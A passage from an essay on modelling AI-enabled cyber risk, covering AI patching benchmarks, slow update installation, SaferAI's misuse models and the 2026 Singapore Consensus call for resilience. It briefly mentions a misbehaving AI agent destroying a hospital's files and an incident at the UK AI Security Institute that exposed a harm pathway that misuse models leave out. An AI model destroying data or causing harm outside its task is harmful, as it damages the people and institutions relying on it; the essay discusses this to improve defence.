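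Murray and colleagues also say they could readily extend their models to defence. Some of the necessary tests exist. BountyBench includes tasks in which AI must repair a flaw, and a newer benchmark from Vals AI checks whether a repair stops the original attack and passes hidden tests. But writing a repair is only part of the problem. In the PHP case, the fixes were available on 21 October, and tens of millions of services apparently still lacked them a week later. A model of defence therefore needs a factor for how fast people install updates, which no test of AI can measure.

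The last reply is that an explicit model can be useful even when wrong, because critics can see which part failed. The espionage case supports this, since a critic of SaferAI's estimate can point to the assumed number of attempts per attacker as the likely error.

This works only if the fault lies in something the model includes. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute doesn't contradict any number in SaferAI's models, and all nine models could be accurate while harm of that kind grew. Until somebody describes a mechanism, nobody can link it to other models or estimate the defence against it. Revision can then begin only after the first case, which may already be a disaster.

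Experiments can sometimes provide the first case without the harm of a real incident, as the institute's test did when it revealed a pathway that misuse models leave out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) calls for better models of how attackers might use AI and for harder tests that keep pace with AI's progress. It also makes society's ability to withstand misuse and failures a separate research area, because prevention alone has not been enough. A hospital with good backups can restore its files whether a ransomware gang or a misbehaving AI agent destroyed them, even if no analyst had anticipated how it would happen.
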